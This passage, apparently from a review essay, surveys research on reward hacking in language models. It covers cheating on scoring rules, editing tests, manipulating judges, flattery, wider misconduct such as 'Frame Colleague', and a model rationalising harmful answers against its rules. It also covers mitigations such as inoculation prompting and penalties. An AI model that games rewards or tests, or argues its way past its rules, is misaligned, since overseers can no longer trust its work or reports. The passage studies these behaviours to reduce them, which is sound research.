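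*School of Reward Hacks* (Mia Taylor and colleagues, 2025) used simpler tasks. Models learned to imitate answers that exploited a stated scoring rule, such as a thank-you note filled with words like "grateful" because a grader would count them. The models then cheated on new tasks, and some misbehaved in other ways. Because the models learned by imitation, the result shows that cheating can spread to new tasks without any reward for it. It is weaker evidence of how far cheating spreads when a model discovers it through reinforcement learning.

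In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of how a small shortcut could lead to worse conduct. A reward compresses what people want into a simple score, so good and bad behavior can earn the same score, and strong training finds the easiest way to get it. They sort the results into four levels: a model may exploit superficial features such as length, use a shortcut in place of real reasoning, manipulate the judge, or interfere with the tests and tools around it. They argue that the model may learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, which would help it cheat elsewhere and could lead to deception. The experiments on open models support the claim about cheating elsewhere better than the claim about deception. Models cheated on new coding tasks fairly often, but severe misconduct appeared only in some models and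 some runs.

### When the prompt permits cheating

In inoculation prompting, researchers tell a model during training that it may or should use a loophole, then remove the instruction when they test the model. Khalifa and colleagues found that this nearly eliminated cheating once the instruction was gone, even though the model had been explicitly encouraged and rewarded for cheating during training. The method also reduced the number of puzzles the model solved correctly early in training, and the model only partly recovered.

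They also tried prohibiting cheating in the prompt, which reduced cheating but damaged honest performance. Under the stricter version, the model stopped solving puzzles altogether. Penalties for detected cheating worked better, and larger penalties also reduced cheating on HumanEval, from 38 to 15 percent. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared inoculation prompting with penalties on a coding task with editable tests and in medical conversations where part of the reward was for flattery. The best interventions performed about as well as training without a loophole.

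Anthropic's study reported that inoculation prompting also limited the spread of misconduct. Golechha and colleagues got a less clear result with Olmo 7B. They trained it under six versions of the prompt, some encouraging cheating and others discouraging it. The model learned to cheat under all six, soonest when asked to and latest when told not to. But on two of the tests of wider misconduct, including Frame Colleague, it misbehaved most often under inoculation prompts.

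Where the method works, the number of rewarded acts does not easily explain why. A model with permission to cheat starts cheating sooner, so it probably collects more rewards for cheating than a model without permission. If each reward simply made cheating more common, the model with permission should cheat more afterward, but it cheats less.

A table with a separate row for each prompt could account for part of this. Rewarding cheating with permission would raise cheating only in that prompt's row, and the model would behave as before once the permission was gone. But separate rows cannot explain why cheating on code leads to misconduct on unrelated tasks, or why permission would reduce it. Explaining that requires shared weights, which let an update strengthen whatever the rewarded attempt has in common with other behavior. The same edit is obedient if the user requested it and disobedient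 if the user prohibited it, and this is what it has in common with behavior on other tasks. The requested edit is not rule-breaking in the sense used here, because no rule against it applies.

The experiments also do not exclude a simpler explanation, that a model with permission may already cheat in most of its attempts, which leaves training little to change. Suppose training raises the cheating rate from 2 to 95 percent without permission, and from 90 to 95 percent with it. The odds of cheating, meaning its share divided by the share of everything else, are multiplied by about 930 without permission and by about 2 with it. In the softmax table, the logits must move about nine times as far without permission. Permission might protect a model partly by making the update smaller and partly by changing what the act means. Testing this would require training runs that change the weights by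 similar amounts with and without permission.

Khursheed and colleagues studied nearly the reverse case, in which training rewarded something that a model had learned not to do. They taught gpt-oss-20b written rules that included avoiding harm, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as math problems. Without the rules, the rate of harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 training steps. With the rules, it reached 60 percent by step 60 and caught up by step 120. A model that had learned only the other rules changed about as slowly, so the rule against harm does not explain the delay.

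The rules had a clearer effect on the models' reasoning. In 92 percent of the harmful answers from models trained on the rules, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for instance because a weapon was small, compared with 34 percent for the model without such training. Rewarding an answer can also make an excuse that comes before it more common, as with the pointless comment in the earlier coding example. Khursheed and colleagues then put the rules back into the prompt, and separately began the model's reasoning with a reminder of them. Neither change brought the rate of harmful answers back down close to its original level.
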